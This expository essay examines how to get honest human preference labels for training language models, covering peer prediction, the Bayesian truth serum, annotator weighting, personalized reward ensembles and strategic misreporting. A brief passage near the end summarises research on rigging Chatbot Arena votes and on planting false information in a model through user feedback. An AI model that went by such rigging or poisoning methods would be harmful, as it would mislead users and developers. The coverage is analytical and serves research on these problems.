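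When annotators are reporting their tastes, the scheme can pay them to lie. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, everybody knows this, and a match pays one dollar. Someone who prefers B expects 70 cents if she reports A and 30 cents if she reports B. If a third of B's supporters report A, 80% of reports favor A instead of 70%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.39. If they all do, the company sees a unanimous preference for A and has no record of the disagreement. Even with honest reports, ordinary training with a small penalty weight gives a minority's favorite very little probability.

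Those who stay honest earn less than half as much as A's supporters for the same work, and some will presumably find another job. The remaining annotators then represent the population less well, even if each of them reports truthfully.

Output agreement elicits honest answers from people who think they are in the majority, but fails with those who know they are not. Suppose nobody knows the split, and everyone starts out regarding all splits as equally likely. Someone who prefers B has then seen one preference, her own, and by Bayes' rule should expect two thirds of the others to share it, so her best strategy is to answer honestly.

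The same pressure can arise without a bonus. Many platforms estimate workers' reliability from how often they agree with the consensus, then give those rated reliable more weight or better-paid tasks. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that a standard method of this kind, expectation–maximization, rewards siding with the majority. Suppose the method starts by assuming that each of five workers is right 70% of the time, and four of them have answered A. It then estimates a 99% chance that the fifth is right if he answers A and a 7% chance if he answers B, whichever answer is correct.

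### Peer prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to reward honesty even from someone who expects her peers to disagree. The company uses each annotator's answer to predict what a peer will say, and pays the annotator according to how accurate that prediction is. They called this the peer-prediction method, and "peer prediction" is now the general name for schemes that pay people based on how their answers relate statistically to other people's.

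Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A. Annotators who prefer A expect 76% of their peers to prefer A, and those who prefer B expect 56%. When an annotator reports a preference, the company takes the forecast that goes with that preference and compares it with one peer's report, counting A as 1 and B as 0. It pays 1 minus the squared error. If an annotator who prefers B reports B, her expected payment is 0.754. If she reports A, it is only 0.714, because the company uses the 76% forecast, which she thinks is too high. She does better by reporting B, even though she expects most of her peers to report A.

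The company has to know both forecasts, and annotators have to hold them. The midpoint between 56% and 76% is 66%, and a supporter of B who thinks that more than 66% of her peers prefer A does better by lying. That includes any supporter of B who knows the true figure of 70%.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls the assumption of shared prior beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace this assumption. Its participants are language models that answer questions and serve as one another's peers. It is less clear whether the result would carry over to human annotators with different tastes.

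### Subtracting chance agreement

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a scheme in 2013 that removes the need to know anyone's forecasts. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) calls it seminal and refers to it as the Correlated Agreement mechanism. Each annotator answers several questions. The company picks one question $b$ that annotator $i$ shares with a peer $j$, another question $p$ that only $i$ answered, and a third question $q$ that only $j$ answered. If $x_i^b$ is $i$'s answer to question $b$, the bonus is

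$$\mathbf{1}\big[x_i^b = x_j^b\big] - \mathbf{1}\big[x_i^p = x_j^q\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first term rewards agreement about the same thing. The second subtracts agreement about different things, which can only be due to habit or chance.

The correction is valuable when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose careful annotators label 90% of responses harmless and the rest harmful, and two of them agree on the same response 92% of the time. Someone who clicks "harmless" without reading agrees with a careful annotator 90% of the time. If output agreement pays a dollar per match, the careful annotator therefore earns an average of only two cents more per response. The correction subtracts the rate at which the two annotators would agree on unrelated responses. That rate is 82% for two careful annotators,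 so their bonus averages ten cents. It is 90% for someone who always clicks "harmless" and a careful annotator, so the clicker's bonus averages zero.

The correction does much less for comparisons between two responses. Companies can show the two in random order, in which case a peer picks the first response half the time on an unrelated question, and every strategy has a chance agreement of one half. Suppose that on each question 70% of people prefer one response, and that the peers are honest:

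| Annotator's strategy | Expected match with a peer | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports the more popular response | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Reports honestly, and shares the popular taste on 70% of questions | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Always clicks the first response | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reports honestly, and always prefers the less popular response | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The second column is the first minus one half, so the order stays the same. An annotator whose tastes are opposite to her peers' on every question loses by being honest and would gain by reversing every answer. Even a typical annotator earns more by guessing what is popular than by reporting her own preferences.

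This doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh's result, which assumes that answers are positively correlated: when an annotator prefers the first response, a peer is more likely than usual to prefer it too. People whose tastes oppose their peers' violate this assumption. The result also assumes that an annotator's own preference is her only clue to how a peer will answer a particular question. This is plausible when her preference depends on something she has to work to discover, such as an error in code. But most annotators can probably tell, without consulting their own preferences, that a polite answer will be more popular than a rude one.

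*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* gives some reason to expect truthful reports even from people who don't calculate their best strategy. It considers participants who adjust their strategies from round to round based on what has earned them more. For questions with two possible answers, a family of such learning rules, under a further condition, leads everyone to report truthfully. But a person with minority tastes could just as well learn by trial and error that she earns more by reversing her answers.

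The method is easier to justify when it is applied to claims that are true or false. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2026) uses a version of it to score source documents. A language model breaks a draft summary into claims and records which ones each source supports. Sources score well for informative agreement with the others, though a source that differs from the others may still be right.

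### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec published a different solution, the Bayesian truth serum, in *Science* in 2004. He designed it for subjective questions. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of people will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, so the method can pay a minority more than the majority.

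Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of people who choose answer $k$, let $y_k^r$ be the share that person $r$ predicted, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If person $r$ chose answer $a$, the score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} \;+\; \alpha\sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_k^r}{\bar{x}_k}.$$

The first term is the information score, which rewards answers that are surprisingly common. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

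Suppose 30% of annotators choose B, but everyone predicted that 20% would. B's information score is $\ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41$, and A's is $\ln(0.70/0.80) = -0.13$. With $\alpha = 1$, everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction. B's supporters therefore earn more than A's, whereas under output agreement they would have earned less than half as much. The company can add a fixed amount to everyone's pay to keep it from being negative.

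Honesty is the best strategy because people treat their own taste as evidence about others. Someone who prefers B has a reason that A's supporters lack to think B is popular. She therefore expects the average prediction for B to be too low, which would make B surprisingly common. A's supporters expect the same of A. In the example they turn out to be wrong, but they didn't know this when they answered.

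Prelec's proof assumes that people start from the same beliefs about how tastes are distributed and update them by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that two people draw the same conclusion about everybody else from their own honest answers if and only if those answers match. The sample must be large enough that no one person's answer noticeably changes the averages. Even then, honesty is best only if the others are honest too, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness.

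Annotators who work together for months could easily violate the assumption about beliefs. For instance, once A's supporters notice that blunt answers keep doing better than predicted, they can say they like bluntness and collect 0.41 instead of −0.13. The data would then overstate the minority's share.

Small samples are the more immediate obstacle. Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so there was nothing to average. Even with ten annotators per comparison, each person's answer moves the observed shares by ten percentage points. The company would also have to pay for a prediction alongside every answer. It might sensibly use the method for a small set of contested questions that many people answer and where it particularly wants to know the true split.

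### Bonuses and rankings

Peer-prediction schemes usually guarantee that honesty gives the highest average score, but this guarantees the highest average pay only if pay rises in a straight line with the score. Suppose honest work gives an annotator a score of 5 for certain, while some dishonest strategy gives 0 or 9 with equal probability. Honesty has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the company pays a bonus for scores of 6 or more, only the dishonest strategy can earn it.

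Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore set a stricter standard, under which an honest annotator must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any score a company picks as its threshold. Honest annotators could then expect to earn at least as much as dishonest ones under any bonus scheme in which a higher score never lowers pay. They find that no existing mechanism naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and propose enforced agreement, a mechanism that meets it for questions with two possible answers.

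*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) reaches the same standard for rankings, which InstructGPT's contractors also produced. An annotator's score depends on how many pairs of responses he and one randomly chosen peer put in the same order, a measure known as Kendall's tau. For example, the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C agree on two pairs out of three. The scheme also works when annotators rank only their top few responses or see different subsets of them. In tests on simulated rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences, its scores responded more strongly to report quality than those of the other methods Yu tried.

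Yu's guarantee covers populations such as those the Mallows and Thurstone models describe. In a Mallows model, people's rankings scatter around one central ranking, and rankings further from the center are rarer. In a Thurstone model, each item has one underlying value, which people perceive with random error. In both models, disagreement is noise around a shared standard, and an annotator who doesn't know that standard can do no better than report what he sees.

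In the 60/40 example from the discussion of voting rules, however, some annotators can agree with their peers more often by misreporting. There, 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If people know this, someone in the smaller group agrees with a random peer on 60% of pairs on average if she reports honestly, and on 73% if she copies the larger group's ranking.

Preference training needs a scheme that deals with effort and honesty together, and Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, set out to build one in 2025. Their model of annotators includes both, and its assumptions match those behind reward modeling. They name three conditions that a good mechanism should meet:

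- Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, which presumably means that annotators can't all settle on answers that ignore the responses, such as always clicking the first one.
- $\omega$-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility, a version of the requirement that honesty be the best strategy for each annotator when the others are honest.
- Effort Competitiveness, which by its name concerns whether careful work pays well enough compared with careless work.

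They also propose a mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, but in their abstract they say only that they "hope to prove" it can meet all three conditions, so it is best regarded as a research plan. None of the conditions' names refers to annotators whose tastes differ systematically from their peers', so such differences may remain a problem even if the proof succeeds.

### Weighting annotators by their record

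A company can also reward annotators with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a company that retrains its model in rounds, perhaps weekly. In each round, annotators state the probability that one response is better than another, and the company trains on a weighted average of their reports. It then releases the model, observes which response its customers actually prefer, and updates each annotator's weight:

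$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat{P}_{i,j} - p_j\big)^2\right).$$

Here $\hat{P}_{i,j}$ is annotator $i$'s report on comparison $j$, $p_j$ is 1 or 0 depending on what the customers preferred, $m$ is the number of comparisons in the round, and $\alpha$ is now the size of the adjustment. All weights fall over time, but more slowly for accurate annotators.

Penalizing annotators by their squared error gives them a reason to report honestly. If an annotator believes the probability is $q$ and reports $r$, the expected squared error is $q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$, which is lowest when $r = q$. A cruder rule can reward misreporting. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a platform gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 if he says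 so, but 0.6 if he reports 0.8.

Hao and Duan also prove that the weighted average is eventually nearly as accurate as the best single annotator. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ annotators, its total squared error exceeds that annotator's by at most $3\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. With 100 annotators and 100 rounds, the bound allows an excess of 0.46 per round, while answering 50% every time gives a total error of only 0.25 per round. Lowering the bound to 0.05 per round would take about 8,300 rounds, or 160 years of weekly training. The method may well learn faster in practice. In a 2026 simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had more than 90% of the weight after 500 rounds.

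The proof of honesty assumes that annotators want only to gain as much weight as possible. But Hao and Duan introduce them as people who want to pull the model towards their own preferences, and such people would also want to use their weight. An annotator could report accurately for a year and then exaggerate on the few questions she cares about. In the last round, she has no future weight to lose by exaggerating. The assumption also explains why Hao and Duan's 2024 paper finds that taking the median report leads annotators to lie. The median is strategyproof for people who only want the result to be close to their own view, but the paper's annotators want their own report to be the median, so they try to guess where the middle will be.

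The 2026 paper applies the method to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is busy. Road sensors or transmission records later show who was right, so "the most accurate worker" has a plain meaning. The researchers used reports about radio channels to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, over 20 rounds of 20,000 examples each. Their weighting method had the highest win rate of the methods they tried. They defined a win as a case the trained model got right and the original model got wrong, so the measure doesn't count cases where training made the model worse.

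In the 2024 version, an annotator is accurate if her reports are close to what customers turn out to prefer. When tastes differ, this measure can penalize honest answers. Suppose 70% of customers prefer the more popular response in each comparison. An annotator who always reports 70% for that response has an average squared error of 0.21. A second annotator shares the minority's taste and thinks the question is about her own preferences, so she reports 10%. Her average squared error is 0.57. With $\alpha = 0.2$, her weight after 100 rounds is about 1/2,500 of the first annotator's, even though she answered honestly every time.

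The method therefore has annotators forecast what customers will like, and it favors those who forecast well. This could represent the customers faithfully, since the best forecaster's 70% is the right label. But the annotators' own preferences then have no influence on the result, and neither do those of people who are not yet customers.

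## The case for training several policies instead of one

A developer who trains one policy for everybody has to overrule somebody whenever people disagree. If different people could have different policies, the developer would have fewer disagreements to settle, and people might have less reason to lie about their preferences. Gârbacea argues that training on pooled preferences serves a hypothetical "average user" who may not exist.

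A single model that follows the majority on every preference can still fully suit very few people. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers to cautious ones, 60% prefer short answers to long ones, and 60% prefer plain language to technical language, and that these preferences are independent. The model suits 60% of people on any one preference but only 22% on all three. With ten such preferences, it suits fewer than 1% on all of them.

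Gârbacea claims that personalization would serve people with minority tastes better without making anyone else worse off. The evidence is from other researchers' work, including gains of 15–30% over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized tasks. Gârbacea answers the objection that millions of separate models would cost too much by pointing to adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a shared model for one user. One system serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. Limited data is a harder problem, because if a developer divides people up and trains each model on fewer comparisons, even the majority could end up with a worse model.

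### One policy per group or per person

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward function for each group but then trains a single policy. Park and colleagues propose training a policy for each group as well, and they let the data determine the groups. For $N$ people and $K$ clusters, their method looks for the reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$ that achieve

$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_K}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{k}\;\sum_{j}\log P_{r_k}(o_{ij}),$$

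where $o_{ij}$ is person $i$'s choice in comparison $j$ and $P_{r_k}(o_{ij})$ is the probability of that choice under reward function $r_k$. Each person joins the cluster whose reward function best explains their choices. With more clusters, the members of each are more alike, but there are fewer data for each reward function.

Their other design gives everyone a personal reward function built from shared parts:

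$$r_i(x,y) = \langle \theta_i, \psi(x,y)\rangle.$$

Here $\psi$ is a short list of features that the developer learns from everyone's comparisons, and $\theta_i$ is person $i$'s weights on those features. Suppose 500 people judge responses that have 1,000 raw features. To fit each person separately, the developer must estimate 500,000 weights. If ten combinations of the raw features are enough to describe people's tastes, the developer needs to estimate only 10,000 numbers to define the combinations and 5,000 personal weights. For each new user, the developer then estimates only ten weights.

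The method works only if people's tastes are varied enough to reveal all ten combinations. It also can't substitute other people's answers for a person's own. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error in someone's policy shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of comparisons that person has answered, however many other people take part.

### Reproducing the split on every pair

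Both designs require the developer to know who gave which answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without this information. They train an ensemble, a small set of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1, and then one policy for each. The share of the ensemble that prefers response $y$ to response $z$ is

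$$\hat p(x,y,z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,z)\big].$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this share matches the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. It is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between the two shares is at most $\varepsilon$ on average.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B. A single reward function has to rank either A or B first. If it ranks A first, it represents 100% of annotators as preferring A instead of 70%, and the squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. An ensemble of two reward functions reduces the error to zero if the one that ranks A first has a weight of 0.7 and the one that ranks B first has a weight of 0.3.

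A few reward functions can approximate a population's preferences well, for the same reason that pollsters can use small samples. If the developer could draw $k$ annotators at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most $1/(4k)$. Some ensemble of 25 reward functions must therefore have a typical error of no more than ten percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single prompt.

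In practice, Halpern and colleagues add reward functions one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones. They tested this on four datasets, with up to eight reward functions trained from Meta's Llama-3-8B. On all four, two to four reward functions had a lower error than any single one could achieve. However, the comparison counts only the order in which a reward function ranks responses. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict a 70/30 split, but the test counts that prediction as 100/0. They justify this by noting that the trained policy depends largely on the order.

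An ensemble can also be calibrated on pairs without matching the population's mixture of preferences. Suppose that 70% of people prefer a formal reply to a casual one on one prompt, and 70% prefer a brief reply to a long one on another. An ensemble with a weight of 0.7 on a policy that gives formal, brief replies and 0.3 on one that gives casual, long replies is perfectly calibrated. But the real population might be 40% formal and brief, 30% formal and long, and 30% casual and brief. Nobody in it wants replies that are both casual and long, but anyone who picks the casual policy will get them. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't reveal the true mixture of preferences.

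They describe three ways to use the finished policies:

- The system can get a reply from every policy, then show the user the whole slate or merge the replies into one consensus answer.
- The system can use the policy that best matches a preference the user has declared.
- The system can draw a policy at random, in proportion to the weights. (A maximal lottery also randomizes, but only when no response beats all the others.)

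With the 70/30 split, a choice or a slate can give everybody the answer they prefer, although a slate takes longer to read. A random draw gives A's supporters their preferred answer 70% of the time and B's supporters theirs 30% of the time. That averages 58%, compared with 70% for always answering A. Random selection therefore makes sense where variety is valuable in itself, as in story writing, or where it seems unfair that the same people always lose.

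### When only my own model depends on my answers

Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness for a single policy that depends on everyone's data. Suppose each person instead has a separate policy that depends only on their own report. If the developer gives each person the best policy for the preferences they report, honesty is best, because a lie would get them a policy optimized for preferences they don't have. Exaggeration gains nothing, since no one else's report affects their policy. The limit of $1/k$ of the best possible welfare doesn't apply either, because it concerns a policy that $k$ people share.

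The argument holds only if the annotator is also the user, because a hired worker who will never use the model still has no reason to read carefully.

It also requires the developer to aim for what the user wants. Suppose a user wants jokes in 30% of replies and indicates this by choosing the joking version in 30% of comparisons. If the starting model jokes half the time and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy will almost never joke. To get jokes in 30% of replies, she would have to choose the joking version in about 48% of comparisons.

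People do seem to adjust their behavior in this way. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a custom-built music player. Participants who were told the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told it relied mainly on listening time. Participants also behaved differently if they expected to receive personal recommendations afterwards. In a survey, nearly half said they adjusted their behavior like this on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

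*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that users would mostly not be strategic. It also suggested that they would have less reason to behave strategically if they could state their preferences directly and the system explained its choices. This remedy seems promising for the user who wants some jokes, because she has no conflict with the developer and is only trying to be understood.

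### How pooling brings the incentive back

Few people will answer enough comparisons to train a model on their answers alone, so developers pool data, which lets one person's answers affect other people's models. This problem is clearest when developers group users into clusters and train one model for each. Suppose six users differ only in how formal they want a model to be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three want 0, two want 2 and one wants 5. The developer trains two models, gives each user the closer one, and chooses the pair that minimizes the total distance between users' wishes and their models.

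| | Models trained | Distance for the user who wants 5 | True total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The user who wants 5 claims to want 7 | 0 and 7 | 2 | 6 |

By exaggerating, the sixth user persuades the developer that leaving him out would be worse than merging the other two groups. He gets a model that suits him better, and the two users who wanted 2 have to use a model set to 0.

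Economists know this as the facility location problem, in which a town has to decide where to put several libraries, say, and each resident uses the nearest. The results of Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, carry over to clusters of users whose wishes lie on a line, as in the example:

- With one facility, the median is strategyproof and gives the smallest possible total distance.
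- With two facilities and at least five people, only one strategyproof rule that doesn't randomize treats everyone alike and keeps the total distance within any fixed multiple of the best. It puts the facilities at the two most extreme positions, and with $n$ people the total can be $n-2$ times the best.
- With three or more facilities, no such rule exists.

Randomized rules do better than deterministic ones. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) describes a randomized strategyproof rule for any number of facilities, though the total distance from $n$ people to their nearest facilities can still be $n$ times the minimum. These results are worst cases, and real preferences have more than one dimension, but they show that training more models can make it harder to get honest reports.

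A system that infers a user's tastes from similar people gives users another reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 10% of users are specialists who want technical answers, and the rest are general users. A plain summary appeals to 90% of general users and 60% of specialists. If a specialist says she likes it, the system's estimate of the chance that she is a specialist falls from 10% to 7%. If she says she doesn't, it rises to 31%. She may therefore reject a summary she enjoyed to improve her chances of getting technical answers later.

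*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) proves that users of a recommendation system may misrepresent their preferences even when the system's objective exactly matches theirs. In the paper's model, users exaggerate how much they differ from other groups, and minorities may avoid popular content that they like. One remedy the paper proposes is to tell users that the system won't draw conclusions from content that nearly everyone likes.

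Shared features like those of Park and colleagues can also miss a minority's tastes entirely. A system that can learn only a few patterns will learn the ones that explain the most data, and those usually belong to the majority. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) shows that users with mainstream tastes can correct this by misreporting. If enough of them claim to like a niche item, the system learns the minority's pattern and gives the minority better recommendations. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, 80% of mainstream readers added niche books to their records. A small language model trained on the altered data made much better recommendations to readers of those books, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

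Here the misreports raise welfare, but the same technique would work for a campaign to promote a product or a political view. In a system with millions of users, one person can barely change a shared feature, so the danger comes mostly from organized groups. Such efforts already have willing participants. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had used or avoided content to influence what others saw.

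Learning from each person separately removes the reason to misreport but requires far more answers from everyone. In the earlier example, the developer would have to estimate 1,000 weights for each person instead of ten. Park and colleagues don't resolve this tradeoff, since their guarantees for personalized models assume honest answers and their charge for misreporting applies only to a single pooled model.

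### What people still have to share

Some replies affect people other than the user. A man who wants help spreading a false story about his neighbor may report his preferences honestly, but a model that satisfied them would harm the neighbor. Gârbacea accepts this objection and proposes "bounded personalization". Models would freely adapt style, tone, length and difficulty to each user. They would adapt to users' values on sensitive topics only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of third parties would be the same for everyone.

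The division is sensible, but the original conflict remains for everything in the last category. People still have to agree on one rule about, say, what counts as harming a third party, and those with strong views still have a reason to exaggerate them. Personalization settles the disagreements about style, which were probably the easiest to live with. The boundary is also hard to draw. Gârbacea counts emphasis among the things that mainly affect the user, but what a model emphasizes about an election can affect how its user votes.

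Critics also worry that a personal model will narrow what its user sees. If it learns that someone likes having her opinions confirmed, it may stop challenging them, and she may never discover that she would have changed her mind. Gârbacea replies that developers can require a minimum level of variety, and that many people would ask for it if given the chance. Gârbacea adds that shared models narrow opinion too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%.

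The reply is partly reasonable, but outsiders can detect bias in a shared model more easily than a personal model's influence on its user. Anyone can test the shared model, while the personal model's influence may be visible only in one person's conversations. Honest reporting doesn't protect against this influence either, because a user whose tastes the model has gradually changed will truthfully report the new ones.

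Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small, partly to avoid echo chambers, and suggest removing reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often. One version of their test sets the limit at twice the disagreement rate of the best reward function. Suppose a population splits 70/30 in the same way on every question. The majority's reward function disagrees with a random person 30% of the time and the minority's 70% of the time, so the test removes the minority's and leaves everyone with the majority's policy. The test measures how unusual a view is, so somebody still has to judge whether acting on it would hurt anyone. Gârbacea wants that judgment to come from open deliberation whose results people can contest, but this doesn't settle who should take part.

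## Why reports depart from preferences

Each remedy described so far is designed for a particular cause of bad reports. Strategyproof rules and charges suit people who know how to use their influence, while bonuses and gold questions suit people who don't bother to read. All of them depend on annotators having preferences to report, but some people may form an opinion only when asked, and form a different one the next day. A developer who gets the cause wrong may pay for a remedy that changes nothing, or discard sound answers.

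### Steering a ranking or a model

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is the most obvious opportunity for strategic reporting. Visitors to the website compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by their scores. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings affect companies' publicity, funding and revenue, which gives companies a motive to cheat.

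Researchers have shown that false votes could raise a model's rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used a record of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes, less than 0.06% of the total, could be enough. Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller public record of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. False votes equal to less than 2% of the total moved many models up two or three places, and about 10% moved some up by as many as 20. Models already near the top were harder to move.

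Both teams added false votes to old records instead of casting them on the live site, so they measured how the ranking formula responds to false votes, not how many people cast them or how many of those votes would get past the site's defenses. One person has claimed online to have rigged votes to win bets on the ranking. The site's operators replied that they can discard such votes without the voter noticing. Outsiders can't check either claim.

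False reports could also make a model less accurate. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) argues that user feedback can plant false information that a model then repeats to everyone. However, its success rates above 90% come from a test in which the researchers put false examples directly into the training data.

The best-documented behavior by companies is selective publication, which involves no false votes. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT found that large companies privately tested many versions of a model on LMArena and published only the best result. Meta tested at least 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level, even if every voter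 is honest. LMArena disputes the study's claims, but Meta acknowledged entering a version optimized for the site, and the ordinary version ranked much lower.

Users have also influenced a company's decisions by protesting openly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to withdraw GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but kept it for paying customers after users objected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would consider how many people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it. The protests may have been sincere, but his statement gave people who liked the model a reason to use it more than they otherwise would have.

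The strongest evidence that ordinary people misreport their preferences comes from recommendation systems. Cen and colleagues found that listeners used a music player's buttons differently when they thought the algorithm was tracking them, and about a third of the people Fedorova and colleagues surveyed had tried to influence what others saw. None of this evidence concerns paid annotators, who may have much less to gain, so developers have more reason to worry about strategic reporting on public leaderboards and in everyday products than in ordinary labeling jobs.

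### One annotator among many

If $k$ annotators judge every comparison, one of them can change the share who prefer a response by at most $1/k$, so a single lie has little effect when $k$ is large. In the 60/40 example from the discussion of voting rules, A's supporters could help A under ordinary training by reporting the ranking A, C, B. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 annotators, one such lie raises A's probability from 4.5% to 5.3%. With 1,000 annotators, the lie adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, and few people would go to much trouble for so small a gain.

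The argument fails when people act together, because a group's influence depends on its share of the annotators. If one annotator in ten tells this lie, A's probability rises to about 19%, whether there are 100 annotators or 100,000. On an open website, the group may be one person with many accounts.

A company that supplies annotators can produce the same effect without anyone meaning to lie. Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through two companies. If one supplier provides half of a developer's annotators and trains them to favor cautious answers, half of the labels will lean towards caution. The number of independent opinions is then closer to the number of suppliers than to the number of annotators.

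The argument also tends to use the wrong $k$. MultiPref, a public preference dataset, has 227 annotators, but only four judged each comparison (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, *BA-DPO*, 2026), so each had a quarter of the votes on the comparisons they saw. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors usually had the only vote. An annotator who lies only about one rare topic can have a large effect on how the model handles it, because there are few other labels on that topic to outweigh hers.

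Even when everyone is honest, a large $k$ removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If a shared taste for length leads annotators to choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, hiring more of them brings the measured share closer to 73%, not 50%. Ferrara and colleagues warn that training can amplify this bias.

### Haste and borrowed answers

Liu and colleagues put noise at more than 20% in many datasets, which suggests that careless answers are common. But researchers often have only the disagreement between annotators as evidence, and disagreement is a poor measure of carelessness.

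Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which could reflect guessing or real disagreement. If they all had the same preferences, and each read a share $\eta$ of the items and guessed at random on the rest, two of them would agree with probability $\eta^2 + (1-\eta^2)/2$. A rate of 73% would then mean that each read about 68% of the items. If they read everything, the same rate could mean that opinion split about 84 to 16 on a typical comparison. Better incentives would reduce guessing but wouldn't change real differences of opinion.

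*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis suggesting that annotators disagree more often because of differences of opinion than because of error. More than 30% of examples in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets contained disagreement, but the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of these cases to pure error, such as sloppiness or misread instructions. Carelessness could be more common than these figures suggest, because annotators who all pick the longer response without reading will agree with one another.

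Unpaid voters may be even more careless. Surge AI complains that Chatbot Arena rewards superficial appeal over accuracy, and compares its voters to people who choose a doctor after listening for two seconds. But Surge AI sells human annotation, so it has an interest in making unpaid votes look unreliable.

Annotators can also save effort by giving the two responses to a language model and submitting its choice, so the label records the model's preference instead of their own. Developers would find this hard to detect. A capable model may well give the same answer twice, and it will pass most gold questions, since people and models are likely to agree on easy ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that judge responses in place of people for biases, such as those toward flattery, padding and vagueness. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.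 If annotators relied on models like these, a developer would train the next model on the same biases while believing that they came from people.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues think that many annotators have nothing settled to report, even when they are honest and attentive. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They place annotators' answers on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about the person's values:

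- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view and answers only because the task requires it. It reveals nothing.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it. It also reveals nothing about values, but a clearer task might fix the problem.
- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. It reveals something, but a different wording might have produced a different answer.
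- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, though some genuine preferences are weaker than others.

A constructed preference can still be worth using. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that developers can reasonably train on it. They are concerned that ordinary training treats that person's answer the same as one from somebody with no view.

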